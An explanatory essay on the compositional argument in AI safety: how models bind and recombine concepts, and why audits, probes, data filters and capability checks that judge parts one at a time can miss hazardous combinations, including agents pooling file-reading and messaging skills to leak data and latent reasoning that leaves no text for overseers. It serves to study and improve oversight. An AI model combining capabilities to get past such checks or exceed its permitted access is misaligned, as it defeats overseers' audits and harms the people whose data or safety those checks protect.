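# Can harmless concepts, facts and skills combine into hazardous capabilities inside AI models?

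## The argument and its terms

AI models learn from large collections of text, images and other data, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers and outside researchers therefore look for hazardous capabilities both before and after a model is released. Much of this work examines one item at a time. A filter scores one training document, a classifier reads one property from the model's internal state, or a test measures one skill. However, models are useful largely because they recombine what they have learned. For example, a model can write a limerick about tax law even if nobody has written one before.

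The compositional argument in AI safety combines these two observations. If a model can build a dangerous ability out of harmless parts, checking each part separately may miss the danger. The argument draws on cognitive science and on research into the internals of neural networks. It depends on a few terms, which one everyday example can introduce.

### A black cat

When a model processes the phrase "black dog", it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a vector. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which changes them. A token's vector at any point in this computation is called a representation.

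A toy model might represent phrases with four entries, for black, white, dog and cat. "Black dog" would be (1, 0, 1, 0) and "white cat" would be (0, 1, 0, 1). A model that had processed only those two phrases could still represent "black cat" as (1, 0, 0, 1). *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same animals to explain compositional generalization, the ability to handle combinations of familiar parts that did not occur together in training. Researchers test for this ability by withholding some combinations from training. Lu and colleagues did so with SCAN, an artificial language of commands built from words such as "jump" and "twice", and trained small models on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. The test is much harder to run on a model trained on a large share of the internet, because researchers have to show that the combination was absent from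 the training data.

Real representations are more complicated than the toy example, with hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", and add that some concepts a model uses may have no human name. Researchers usually look for a concept as a direction in the space of possible representations, and call that direction a feature. The further a representation points along the "cat" direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues allow features to be curved shapes as well as straight directions, and they also require that adjusting a feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Models appear to store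 more features than their representations have dimensions, which is called superposition. This works because only a few features are active at any moment, but the features partly overlap and can interfere with one another.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a representation. To build a probe for "cat", a researcher collects representations from texts about cats and from texts about other things, then fits a list of weights w and a number b so that the score w·h + b is high when the representation h comes from a text about cats and low when it does not. An accurate probe shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies cats in the texts, such as talk of litter trays. An inaccurate probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent,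 since a more flexible probe might have succeeded.

The toy model fails when a scene contains two animals. The vectors for "black dog" and "white cat" add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the vectors for "white dog" and "black cat". The sum shows which animals and colours are present, but not which animal has which colour. Distinguishing the two scenes requires binding, an operation that ties a filler (a piece of content) to a role (the position it occupies). Tensor products are one mathematical way to do this. The same problem arises with "the nurse warns the thief" and "the thief warns the nurse", which contain the same words. Separate probes for "nurse", "thief" and "warning" could give identical readings on both sentences.

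### What makes a combination hazardous

For their *TwoHamsters* benchmark of image generators, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote the condition in one line. Let F(x) be true when x is safe under some stated policy, and let ⊕ stand for putting two things together. Then v₁ and v₂ form a hazardous combination when

F(v₁) ∧ F(v₂) ∧ ¬F(v₁ ⊕ v₂)

that is, when v₁ is safe, v₂ is safe, and v₁ combined with v₂ is not. The definition extends to any number of parts: each passes the check, and the whole they form fails it. With three parts or more, every pair may pass as well, so checking pairs would not settle the matter. It would also be laborious, since a thousand parts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

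Whether the condition is informative depends on what counts as a part. Any dangerous text consists of harmless letters, so the condition holds trivially if the parts are small enough. It becomes informative when the parts are the units that an actual audit judges, such as documents, concepts or skills. The policy behind F also matters, and Zhang and colleagues note that region, culture and belief affect which pairings people find harmful. Passing a check is a weaker property than being harmless, because a document that scores just under a filter's threshold passes even though it may contribute a little to a dangerous ability.

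Zhang and colleagues offer the formula as a rule for collecting test cases and say they are not predicting what happens inside a model. The formula does not establish whether any model can carry out the combination, so an argument about hazardous capabilities in models needs more premises.

### The four steps

1. Models store combinations as bound parts: the representation of a situation contains its fillers, each tied to a role.
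2. Models can combine parts that they never met together in training.
3. The resulting whole can be hazardous when none of the parts is.
4. Audits that judge the parts one at a time miss such a whole.

The claim about storage offers one explanation of how models could form new combinations. If models keep fillers and roles separable, they could put a familiar filler into an unfamiliar role. But a model might also reach new combinations another way, for instance by writing out the parts and then working from what it wrote, so the rest of the argument could hold even if the claim about storage is false.

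The argument depends more on the claim about new combinations. If a model could only reproduce combinations from its training data, any hazardous combination would have to appear there in full, and a sufficiently good filter could find it. But models don't always succeed at combining concepts. Lu and colleagues found that models reliably compose two concepts whose representations are nearly at right angles and tend to fail when the representations are close together. A model may therefore manage some combinations and fail at others, and there is no obvious reason why the dangerous ones should all be in the same group.

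A single example is enough to show that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. For policy, it matters more how often this happens and how bad the results are. An offensive picture made by combining two harmless objects is one such example, but it provides little evidence about weapons.

The claim about audits has a weak reading, that the checks developers run today sometimes miss hazardous combinations, and a strong reading, that no check of separate parts can rule them out, however careful it is. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) defends a version of the strong reading, with a formal proof that checking components individually does not guarantee the safety of the system they form. Such a proof does not establish how often these checks fail, so they could still work nearly all the time.

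### Content, facts and skills

People make the compositional argument about at least three kinds of parts, and evidence about one kind does not easily apply to another.

Content combines when two innocent elements acquire an offensive meaning together. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a picture of a Black man and a picture of cotton are each innocuous, but the two together can evoke a racist trope. The model only needs to draw both in one image, and the harm arises from how viewers interpret it. A model could produce such an image without representing the offensive meaning anywhere.

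Facts combine when two statements imply a third. "Dr Hale lives behind the green door" is harmless, and so is "the people behind the green door are away until Sunday". Together they imply that Dr Hale's house is empty. Someone has to draw that inference, and the model is the hazard only if it draws the inference itself. The conclusion is a definite proposition, so a researcher can test for it by asking a question with a right answer. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) applies the idea to censored knowledge. A developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave indirect evidence of it, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

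Skills combine when several abilities together complete a task that none of them completes alone. A burglary, for example, may require reading a floor plan, driving a van and opening a lock, all of which are ordinary skills. Researchers have to measure success at the whole task, which can be much lower than success at its parts. If a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task about 35% of the time. A model that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better, but a model that cannot do one of the steps at all will never complete the task. Tests of individual skills can therefore make a collection of abilities look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

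### Where the parts meet

A model can combine separate pieces of information during training, before anyone has typed a question. *Connecting the Dots*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley and several other institutions, reports training GPT-3.5 further on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337". Asked afterwards, the model could answer that the city was Paris, without having the documents in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. This is awkward for an auditor, because no training document identifies the city. But the model now contains that fact, and a direct question may bring it out.

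Parts can also combine within a single pass through the model. A language model runs its layers once for every token it produces, and each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers can use. A two-hop question, such as the birth year of someone's closest friend, requires the model to find the friend and then the year. When the model answers without writing out the first step, any combining of the two facts happens across its layers. Researchers call this latent reasoning. It leaves no text to read, so an overseer has only the final answer and the model's internal representations to examine. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can perform in one pass.

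The limit is much looser when a model reasons in writing. A model that writes a chain of thought before its answer can write down the friend's name and use it as the starting point for the next step. An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, can likewise look up one fact, run a program, and pass the result on. Some of the parts may then come from outside the model, from a web page or another model. An overseer can read the text and the record of actions, but has to judge the sequence as a whole, because every line may be harmless on its own.

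### Checks that take one part at a time

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sorts safeguards by when they act. Developers can prevent a capability from forming during initial training, try to remove it afterwards, or block its use. A part-by-part audit, a safety check of each concept, fact, skill or component on its own, can occur at any of these points.

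Filters on training data act earliest. Some match keywords or block whole websites, and others use a trained model to classify text. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, simple keyword and website rules more easily remove specific facts, while filters based on models can also remove abstract concepts. The University of Oxford (2025) described a study that combined a keyword blocklist with a classifier and removed about 8–9% of the dataset. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on its Alignment Science Blog that it had given every document d in a training set a harmfulness score s(d) and removed those scoring above a threshold τ. Whether a document is removed under this rule does not depend on any other document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies filtering at the finer level of single tokens.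 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some undesired capabilities, but cautions that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge from them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes moved from the laboratory into use as monitors, which can score each token while the model is still writing. A probe that reads one property at one token is a part-by-part audit. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) is instead a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token. Its developers trained it on long records of agents at work, so it may be able to respond to a sequence. In a related practice called feature review, a reviewer goes through a model's features and flags the worrying ones,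 or compares two versions of a model to find features that further training has added or strengthened. Such a review does not necessarily show which features the model can bind together.

Concept removal goes beyond inspection and changes the model. In the simplest form, a researcher takes the direction w that stands for a concept and subtracts from each representation h the portion that lies along it:

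h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Barez and colleagues describe this operation as a way to test whether a model relies on a property. Imperfect removal can leave traces of the concept behind or damage related concepts. Other methods retrain the model to forget. All of these methods face a difficulty when the hazard is a combination. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the parts are legitimate, so deleting one to prevent the combination also removes that part's harmless uses.

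Tests of single skills come last, when a model is nearly ready for release. They include question sets on one subject and isolated harmful requests that the model should refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both kinds, along with automated end-to-end tasks and exercises in which experts work with the model through the whole development of a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic says it includes these tasks and exercises because catastrophic misuse would take many steps, require much knowledge and skill, and could fail at many points. A developer's full set of tests can therefore cover much more than a part-by-part audit, even when many of the individual tests do not.

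## What can be proved about checking parts one at a time

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Cosimo Spera, March 2026) proves in a few lines that a system can be dangerous even when a check has cleared every part. The proof covers systems in which several AI agents pool what they can do. Some checks of separate parts can still guarantee safety, provided that the auditor knows enough about how the parts combine, so the stronger claim that no such check can ever be enough is only half right.

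### A proof with three capabilities

Spera describes a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. A capability is anything an agent can do or obtain, such as reading a customer's file, and an agent either has it or does not. A rule has one or more preconditions and a result, and it applies only when all its preconditions are present. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. The capabilities are its nodes, and each rule is an arrow that may start from several nodes. Some capabilities are on a forbidden list.

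To find everything that an agent with a set A of capabilities can reach, one computes the closure of A, written cl(A):

1. Start with the capabilities in A.
2. Find a rule whose preconditions are all in the current set, and add its result to the set.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

The procedure must end, because each step adds a new capability and there are only finitely many. The set A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capabilities.

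The theorem needs only three capabilities. Let u₁ be reading private files, u₂ be sending messages outside the company, and f be leaking private files, which is forbidden. The only rule is

{u₁, u₂} → f

If an agent has only u₁, the rule does not fire, so the closure is {u₁} and the agent is safe. An agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. Together, the two agents hold {u₁, u₂}, so the rule fires and the closure becomes {u₁, u₂, f}. The theorem asserts only that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

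The failure depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, the two agents together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone, and separate checks would miss nothing. In this system, if the pair of agents is safe, each agent is safe too, because removing capabilities cannot make a rule fire.

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates the theorem into Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A Datalog program consists of facts and of rules for deriving further facts. The example becomes

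has(u₁) ∧ has(u₂) ⇒ has(f)

has(f) ⇒ forbidden

and a set of capabilities is safe when the program cannot derive "forbidden" from it. The translation works in both directions, so results that database researchers have built up over decades carry over. For example, when a company adds one tool to its system, it can update the list of what its agents can reach without starting again. The translation also makes a limit plain. In this simple part of Datalog, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so a capability can create a danger but never remove one. There is no way to represent a monitor that makes a dangerous tool safe to use.

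A similar failure can occur when the parts are errors. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proves this for the data that agents receive from their tools. In its example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a recorded risk score of 0.46. The score is labelled as coming from a credit check, which has a limit of 0.60, but the label may be out of date and the score may really come from a sanctions screening, which has a limit of 0.52. The true score may also be up to 0.10 higher than the recorded one. If only the label is wrong, the agent can still approve the transaction, because 0.46 is below 0.52. The same is true if only the score is wrong, because 0.56 is below 0.60. But if both are wrong, the agent should not approve it, because 0.56 exceeds 0.52. With these limits, any recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 passes both separate checks and can fail the joint one. *CAGE*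 closes this gap by testing the worst possible score under every possible source, so that the errors are checked in combination.

### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. In the example about leaked files, {u₁, u₂} is such a set. So is {f}, since someone might give an agent the forbidden capability directly. A complete list of these sets makes safety easy to check, because a collection is unsafe exactly when it contains one of them. Every unsafe collection contains one because we can keep removing members as long as the rest remains unsafe, and when no more can be removed, a minimal unsafe set is left.

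It is easy to leave something off a list of minimal unsafe sets. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) works through a telephone company's customer service system with twelve capabilities and six rules. Two of the capabilities are forbidden: changing a customer's payment method or amount, and exporting account data in bulk. Spera gives two minimal unsafe sets. One contains only the payment change, and the other contains reading billing histories and reading payment records, which together lead to the bulk export.

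By his own rules, though, an agent that can classify a customer's request can read billing histories, and if it can also look up the customer, it can read payment records. Classifying requests and looking up customers together therefore also lead to the bulk export. These two elementary capabilities form a minimal unsafe set missing from his list, which should have five sets. All three agents in his example have both capabilities, so each is already unsafe alone, and the example does not illustrate the theorem. The theorem is unaffected. A computer running the closure procedure would have caught the mistake, but this system had only six rules, all of them written down.

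The time needed to work with minimal unsafe sets depends on the task. Computing a closure is fast, since the time grows roughly in line with the total length of the rules. Testing whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is also fast. The definition allows us to do this by computing the closure of the set, then computing it again with each member left out in turn, which makes eleven computations for a set of ten capabilities. Spera nevertheless calls this problem coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P = NP, an equation that most computer scientists believe to be false. Finding one minimal unsafe set inside an unsafe collection is also fast, because the discarding procedure has to try each member only once.

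Listing every minimal unsafe set can be infeasible because there may be so many. Suppose that a forbidden ability needs 20 components, and that an agent can get each component directly or derive it from either of two other capabilities. This system has only 61 capabilities and 41 rules, but there are three ways to supply each component, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, minimal unsafe sets.

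### How many combinations, and how many of them are dangerous

An auditor who does not know the rules has to test combinations to find the dangerous ones. With n concepts, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 10,000 concepts, that is about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. At a thousand tests per second, the pairs would take 14 hours, the triples more than five years, and sets of four about 13,000 years.

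These figures describe the work required if the checker doesn't know the rules. With the rules, the checker can compute one closure for all 10,000 concepts together, without listing any pairs. The figures also don't measure how many of the combinations are dangerous, and presumably nearly all are harmless.

Spera measured how often AI systems' tool use involves joint dependencies, meaning steps that need several earlier capabilities at once. For example, an agent may need both a date and a destination before it can search for flights. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 tool-use records from two public benchmarks contain at least one joint dependency (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies from the records, and two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand to check it. TaskBench came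 with its dependencies marked.

The 42.6% figure therefore measures ordinary dependencies in ordinary tasks. It supports the assumption that rules with several preconditions are common, but it doesn't estimate how often safe parts form a dangerous whole. Spera blurs this distinction in the Datalog paper, where he describes the records as customer service sessions and treats planning errors in them as cases of safe sets producing something forbidden, but the errors were actually cases where a planner took a step before all of that step's preconditions were met.

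Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, come closer to measuring danger. They searched for unsafe pairs in ClawHub, a public registry of "skills", or add-ons that extend an AI agent. They collected 1,520 skills and used a program to label each skill's capabilities from a list of eight, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also defined ten forbidden patterns, one of which combines those two capabilities.

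Wang and colleagues found that 651 of the skills matched no forbidden pattern on their own. When they pooled the capabilities of both skills in each of the 211,575 possible pairs, 22.25% of the pairs matched at least one pattern. Their program is designed to flag too much rather than too little, so they sampled 200 matches, asked two language models to assess each one, and had a human reviewer make the final decision. After weighting for how common each pattern was, they estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. The share of risky pairs is a different figure because a pair can match several patterns, and they put it at about 4% and at most 6.8%.

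If that is right, roughly one pair in 25 carries a real risk that scanning skills one at a time would miss. This is much less than 22%, but still high for a registry whose users often install several skills. The estimate assumes that an agent can use all its installed skills in the same session, which some systems prevent. It also covers only the ten patterns the researchers thought of in advance. The remedy for those patterns is easy, because their checker can pool the installed skills' capabilities and compare them with the list in under a millisecond.

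### When checking the parts is enough

Suppose an auditor knows that there are exactly three hazardous recipes, {A, B}, {B, C} and {D, E}. Removing B breaks the first two, and removing D breaks the third. The remaining parts, A, C and E, contain no complete recipe, so every combination of them is safe. The auditor can therefore work part by part, rejecting B and D and accepting everything else, without examining any pairs.

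Mathematicians call {B, D} a hitting set because it contains at least one member of every recipe. The same reasoning works for any number of recipes of any size. Finding the smallest hitting set is hard in general, but a larger one is just as safe, though it means giving up more parts than necessary.

This is consistent with Spera's theorem, which concerns audits that accept every part that is safe alone. B is safe alone, but this auditor rejects it because of what it could become part of. The strong reading is therefore true of audits that judge a part only by its own harmfulness, but not of audits that also consider the recipes it belongs to. Guaranteeing safety this way also removes B's harmless uses, which is the difficulty Zhang and colleagues raised. A developer might accept that loss if B were a specialised laboratory technique, but losing basic chemistry would make the model much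 less useful.

The guarantee also requires the list of recipes to be complete. If {A, C} is also hazardous and nobody has noticed, removing B and D leaves that recipe intact. A removed ingredient must also stay removed. In the telephone company's system, taking away an agent's access to billing histories achieves nothing as long as the agent can classify requests, because one of the rules restores that access. A complete list of minimal unsafe sets accounts for such indirect routes, but a list of the obvious recipes may not. Data filtering has the same problem if a model can infer the removed material from what remains.

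An auditor does not need a full list of recipes if they know that every recipe, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least one ingredient on the rejected list. Controls on nuclear weapons rely on this kind of knowledge. Every design needs fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors who track that material do not have to anticipate every design. Whether dangerous knowledge has similar bottlenecks is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields such as biological weapons and computer intrusion.

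### Applying the theorem to a model

The mathematics behind these results is old. Spera acknowledges that the connection between such rules and formal logic is classical. Spera's contribution is mainly to apply it to AI agents. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier computer security result by McCullough, who showed that two systems can each keep secret activity from affecting what other users can observe, a property called non-interference, but lose that property when they are connected.

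Spera also has a commercial interest in the method. He works at the company Minerva CQ, has filed for a patent on the method, and projects, without any measurements from a working system, that it would be worth $20.7 million a year to a large telephone company. His commercial interest doesn't affect the three-capability proof, which anyone can check in a minute, but it is a reason to be more careful with the surrounding claims, some of which are wrong.

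A bigger limitation for the compositional argument is that the proof does not cover learned representations. It takes the capabilities and rules as given. A company that connects a dozen software tools can write down many of the rules because it knows what each tool does. Nobody can do this for the concepts a large language model acquires in training. Spera's agents are also separate until someone connects them, whereas a model already contains all its parts, which are separate only in the auditor's list.

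The theorem applies to a model only if some hazardous ability depends on at least two parts, the audit clears each of those parts, and the model can combine them. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In Spera's system, an agent that has all the preconditions automatically has the result, but a model may hold two pieces of knowledge without being able to use them together. Similarly, someone who owns a French dictionary and a French grammar cannot necessarily translate a French novel. Lu and colleagues found that models combine some pairs of concepts reliably and fail on others, which suggests that such failures are common.

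The guarantee from removing ingredients requires more:

- The known recipes must cover every route to the hazard, or at least every route must pass through something the auditor has removed.
- Each capability must be either present or absent. A model may instead succeed at a step 60% of the time, so developers also need tests of whole tasks, such as multi-step cyber-attacks.
- Gaining a capability must never make the system safer. A model that learns to recognise dangerous requests and refuse them breaks this condition.
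- The list of forbidden results must be the same in every context.

Spera acknowledges most of these limits. His translation into Datalog does not directly cover capabilities that someone can revoke, that work only with some probability, or whose meaning depends on context. The consequences depend on how the conditions are broken. An auditor who assumes that the model can combine everything it knows will overestimate the danger, which is wasteful but safe. But if the auditor overlooks a recipe, a dangerous model may pass the audit.

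One theory begins with learned representations. In *When Does Composition Compose?*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry define a measure of how closely a model's internal way of combining concepts matches the true structure of the task. They prove that if a model combines concepts faithfully enough, a researcher can calculate a safety guarantee from data about single concepts, without observing any new combination. They tested the theory on several benchmarks, including SCAN, and on two language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

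"Safety" has a different meaning in this result than it does for a part-by-part auditor looking for hazards. Karuturi and colleagues use their audit to predict whether a model will fail on unfamiliar combinations of concepts. A model with the highest score would combine its concepts correctly, including any that are hazardous together.

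## How vectors can store combinations

Researchers argued over whether a list of numbers can hold a combination long before language models existed. In 1988 the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn published a critique of connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units can explain the mind. They pointed out that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and argued that the networks of their day could not explain it.

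Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist who has memorised one may be able to order soup but not to say that it is raining, because each phrase has to be learned separately. Native speakers have no such gaps in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by arguing that the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They expected animals to be systematic too, so that an animal able to learn to pick out a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square.

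Filtering the training data could be enough for a model that worked like a phrase book. But a systematic model that can represent one arrangement of some parts can also represent the other arrangements, even if none of them appeared in its training data.

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered and rejected the idea that a network could store combinations by having a separate feature for every pairing, such as "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one whom someone loves". If these two features have no internal parts, they are no more closely related to each other than either is to the feature "has a handle", and nothing would explain why a mind that has one of them always has the other.

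### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered the critique with a formula. Give every filler a vector f and every role a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, multiply each entry of f by each entry of r. The results form a table of numbers, the outer product f ⊗ r. Then add up the tables for all the pairs in the structure:

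h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Take "the nurse warns the thief". Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the patient. Let nurse = (1, 0) and thief = (0, 1), and let agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Binding nurse to agent puts a 1 in the top left corner of the table, and binding thief to patient puts a 1 in the bottom right:

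| The nurse warns the thief | agent | patient |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1 | 0 |
| thief | 0 | 1 |

The reverse sentence gives a different table:

| The thief warns the nurse | agent | patient |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0 | 1 |
| thief | 1 | 0 |

A probe for "nurse" that ignores roles adds up the nurse row, and one for "thief" adds up the thief row. Both probes give 1 for both sentences, so an auditor who had only these readings could not tell the sentences apart. Unbinding distinguishes them by recovering the agent. Multiplying the table by the agent vector (1, 0) picks out the first column, which is (1, 0), the nurse, for the first sentence and (0, 1), the thief, for the second.

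This was easy because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose instead that patient = (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with agent. The table for "the nurse warns the thief" now has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is the nurse vector plus 0.6 times the thief vector. Smolensky calls this contamination "intrusion". For role vectors of equal length, its size is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6.

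A better unbinding vector, u = (1, −0.75), removes the intrusion. It gives 1 when multiplied by agent and 0 when multiplied by patient, so multiplying the table by u gives exactly (1, 0). Smolensky proved that such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. However, they are more sensitive to noise. If two role vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.99, the unbinding vector has a length of about 7 and can magnify errors in the table about sevenfold. This may be related to Lu and colleagues' finding that models tend to fail at combining concepts whose representations are close together, although they measured overlap between concepts, not roles.

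Linear independence also requires at least as many dimensions as roles. A network can store more roles than it has dimensions if some confusion between them is acceptable. Smolensky showed that when the role vectors point in random directions in N dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Readings therefore get worse gradually as a structure grows, with no sharp limit on capacity.

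### Few parts, many wholes

Tensor products can represent many combinations with a small set of filler-role pairs, each of which is a word in a particular grammatical role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Each occupation can be the subject or the object, so there are 77 + 5 + 77 = 159 pairs. These pairs describe up to 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences, including those that use the same occupation twice. An auditor could inspect every pair in an afternoon without examining any complete sentence.

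The network can build all the pairs from 82 filler vectors and 3 role vectors, instead of needing 159 unrelated vectors. The reduction is much larger for 10,000 words and 20 roles, where 10,020 vectors generate 200,000 pairs. "Nurse as agent" and "nurse as patient" share the nurse vector, so they are related in a way that two atomic features are not. Fodor and Pylyshyn had found this kind of relation missing.

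*Systematicity redux* presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, connectionism fails as a theory of the mind. If networks explain it by implementing a system of symbols, connectionism is not an alternative to the symbolic theory that Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's work among several proposed solutions and says it was generally unclear whether these had succeeded.

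Tensor products allow a network to be systematic but do not guarantee it. A designer could build a network with a vector for the nurse as agent and none for the nurse as patient. The formula alone therefore does not explain why minds with such gaps never seem to occur, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. Smolensky doubted that the learning methods of 1990 were powerful enough for networks to find good representations of language on their own, which was one reason to design the representations by hand.

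For AI safety, it matters much more whether ordinary training produces representations of this kind than whether a network counts as a rival to the symbolic theory or an implementation of it. The latter matters little because a model that implements symbols in vectors can combine dangerous parts just as well as one that does something more original. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that ordinary training does produce such representations, but only inspecting trained models can settle the question.

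### Binding at a fixed length

Tensor products become very large. If the filler and role vectors have 512 entries each, their tensor product has 262,144. Representing "the guard knows that the nurse warns the thief" requires binding the whole inner sentence to a role of its own, which increases the number of entries to about 134 million. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by binding two vectors into a third of the same length.

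Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, does this with an operation called circular convolution. If the role is c = (c₀, c₁, c₂) and the filler is x = (x₀, x₁, x₂), the bound vector t has the entries

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

These are the nine products in the outer product, added in groups of three. For example, the role (1, 2, 0) and the filler (3, 0, 1) give t = (5, 6, 1). Adding the bound vectors of several pairs stores those pairs in one vector, which still has only three entries.

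The compression loses information, so unbinding is only approximate. To unbind, Plate uses a matching operation called circular correlation. The first entry of the result is c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂, and each later entry shifts t along by one more place. In the example, the result is (17, 8, 11). Dividing by 5, the squared length of the role vector, gives (3.4, 1.6, 2.2), whereas the actual filler was (3, 0, 1). The entries are ranked correctly by size, but the last two are much too large. Plate therefore adds a clean-up step, which compares the noisy result with every filler stored in the system and picks the closest.

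The scheme works much better with long random vectors, whose errors tend to cancel out in the comparison. In one of Plate's examples, a vector of 512 numbers easily holds three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items. Identifying one item among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the six items in three pairs take at most 60 bits, far less than 512 numbers can store. The vector holds enough information to recognise the items but not to reconstruct them accurately.

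Each additional pair adds noise to every reading. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, derive a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/m for each entry when a vector stores m pairs. With three pairs, the noise in each entry is three times as strong as the signal. The clean-up step can still find the right item because it pools the evidence from all 512 entries. It scores each candidate by its dot product with the noisy result, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The variances that Plate reports allow a rough calculation of these scores for 512 numbers and 1,024 items:

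| Pairs stored | Score of the right item | Typical score of the strongest wrong item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, give or take 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 1, give or take 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1, give or take 0.45 | 1.44 |

With three pairs, the system nearly always picks the right item. With 30, it often picks a wrong one, and with 100 it usually does. Plate found that the number of pairs a vector can hold grows roughly in proportion to its length.

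Similar items are easier to confuse. In one of Plate's simulations, the vectors for people shared a "person" component. When he unbound the agent from "Mark ate the fish", Mark scored 0.62, but John scored 0.47 and Paul 0.41, although neither was in the sentence. In "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", the eater was one level deeper. When Plate extracted the eater's vector without first cleaning up the inner sentence, the score for Mark was only slightly higher than for Paul, at 0.27 to 0.23.

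The vectors for whole sentences in this simulation also reflected structure. "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.33 with "The fish saw John", which contains the same words, and 0.71 with "John saw Mark", which has John in the same role.

This noise would limit the model as well as its auditor. If a representation contains so many pairs that nobody can tell which filler belongs to which role, the model cannot make much use of the combination either. But training may have given the model a better method of unbinding than the auditor has, so the model may be able to recover pairs that the auditor cannot.

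### What a probe could read

A list of the concepts present doesn't record how they relate, such as who does what to whom in a sentence. McCoy and colleagues point out that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols. Similarly, a command that copies a backup over the original file can contain the same elements as one that copies the original over the backup, but only the first destroys recent work.

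The auditor is better off if the roles are known. Unbinding involves only multiplying by fixed numbers and adding, so a linear probe can do it. Zhang and McCoy derive such a probe for representations of the form

h = W vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

where vec writes the table out as one long list, W mixes and rescales its entries, and b shifts them. This allows for models whose representations look nothing like a tidy table. The probe undoes the mixing as far as possible, unbinds the role, and compares the result with the known fillers. Each of these steps is linear, so they combine into a single set of probe weights.

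An auditor who had the vectors for fillers and roles could therefore build a probe for "thief as agent" without an example of a thief doing anything. The auditor would be relying on the same regularity that would let a model form an unfamiliar combination. This would not work if the model stored each combination as an atomic feature, because a probe for "thief as patient" would not help find "thief as agent".

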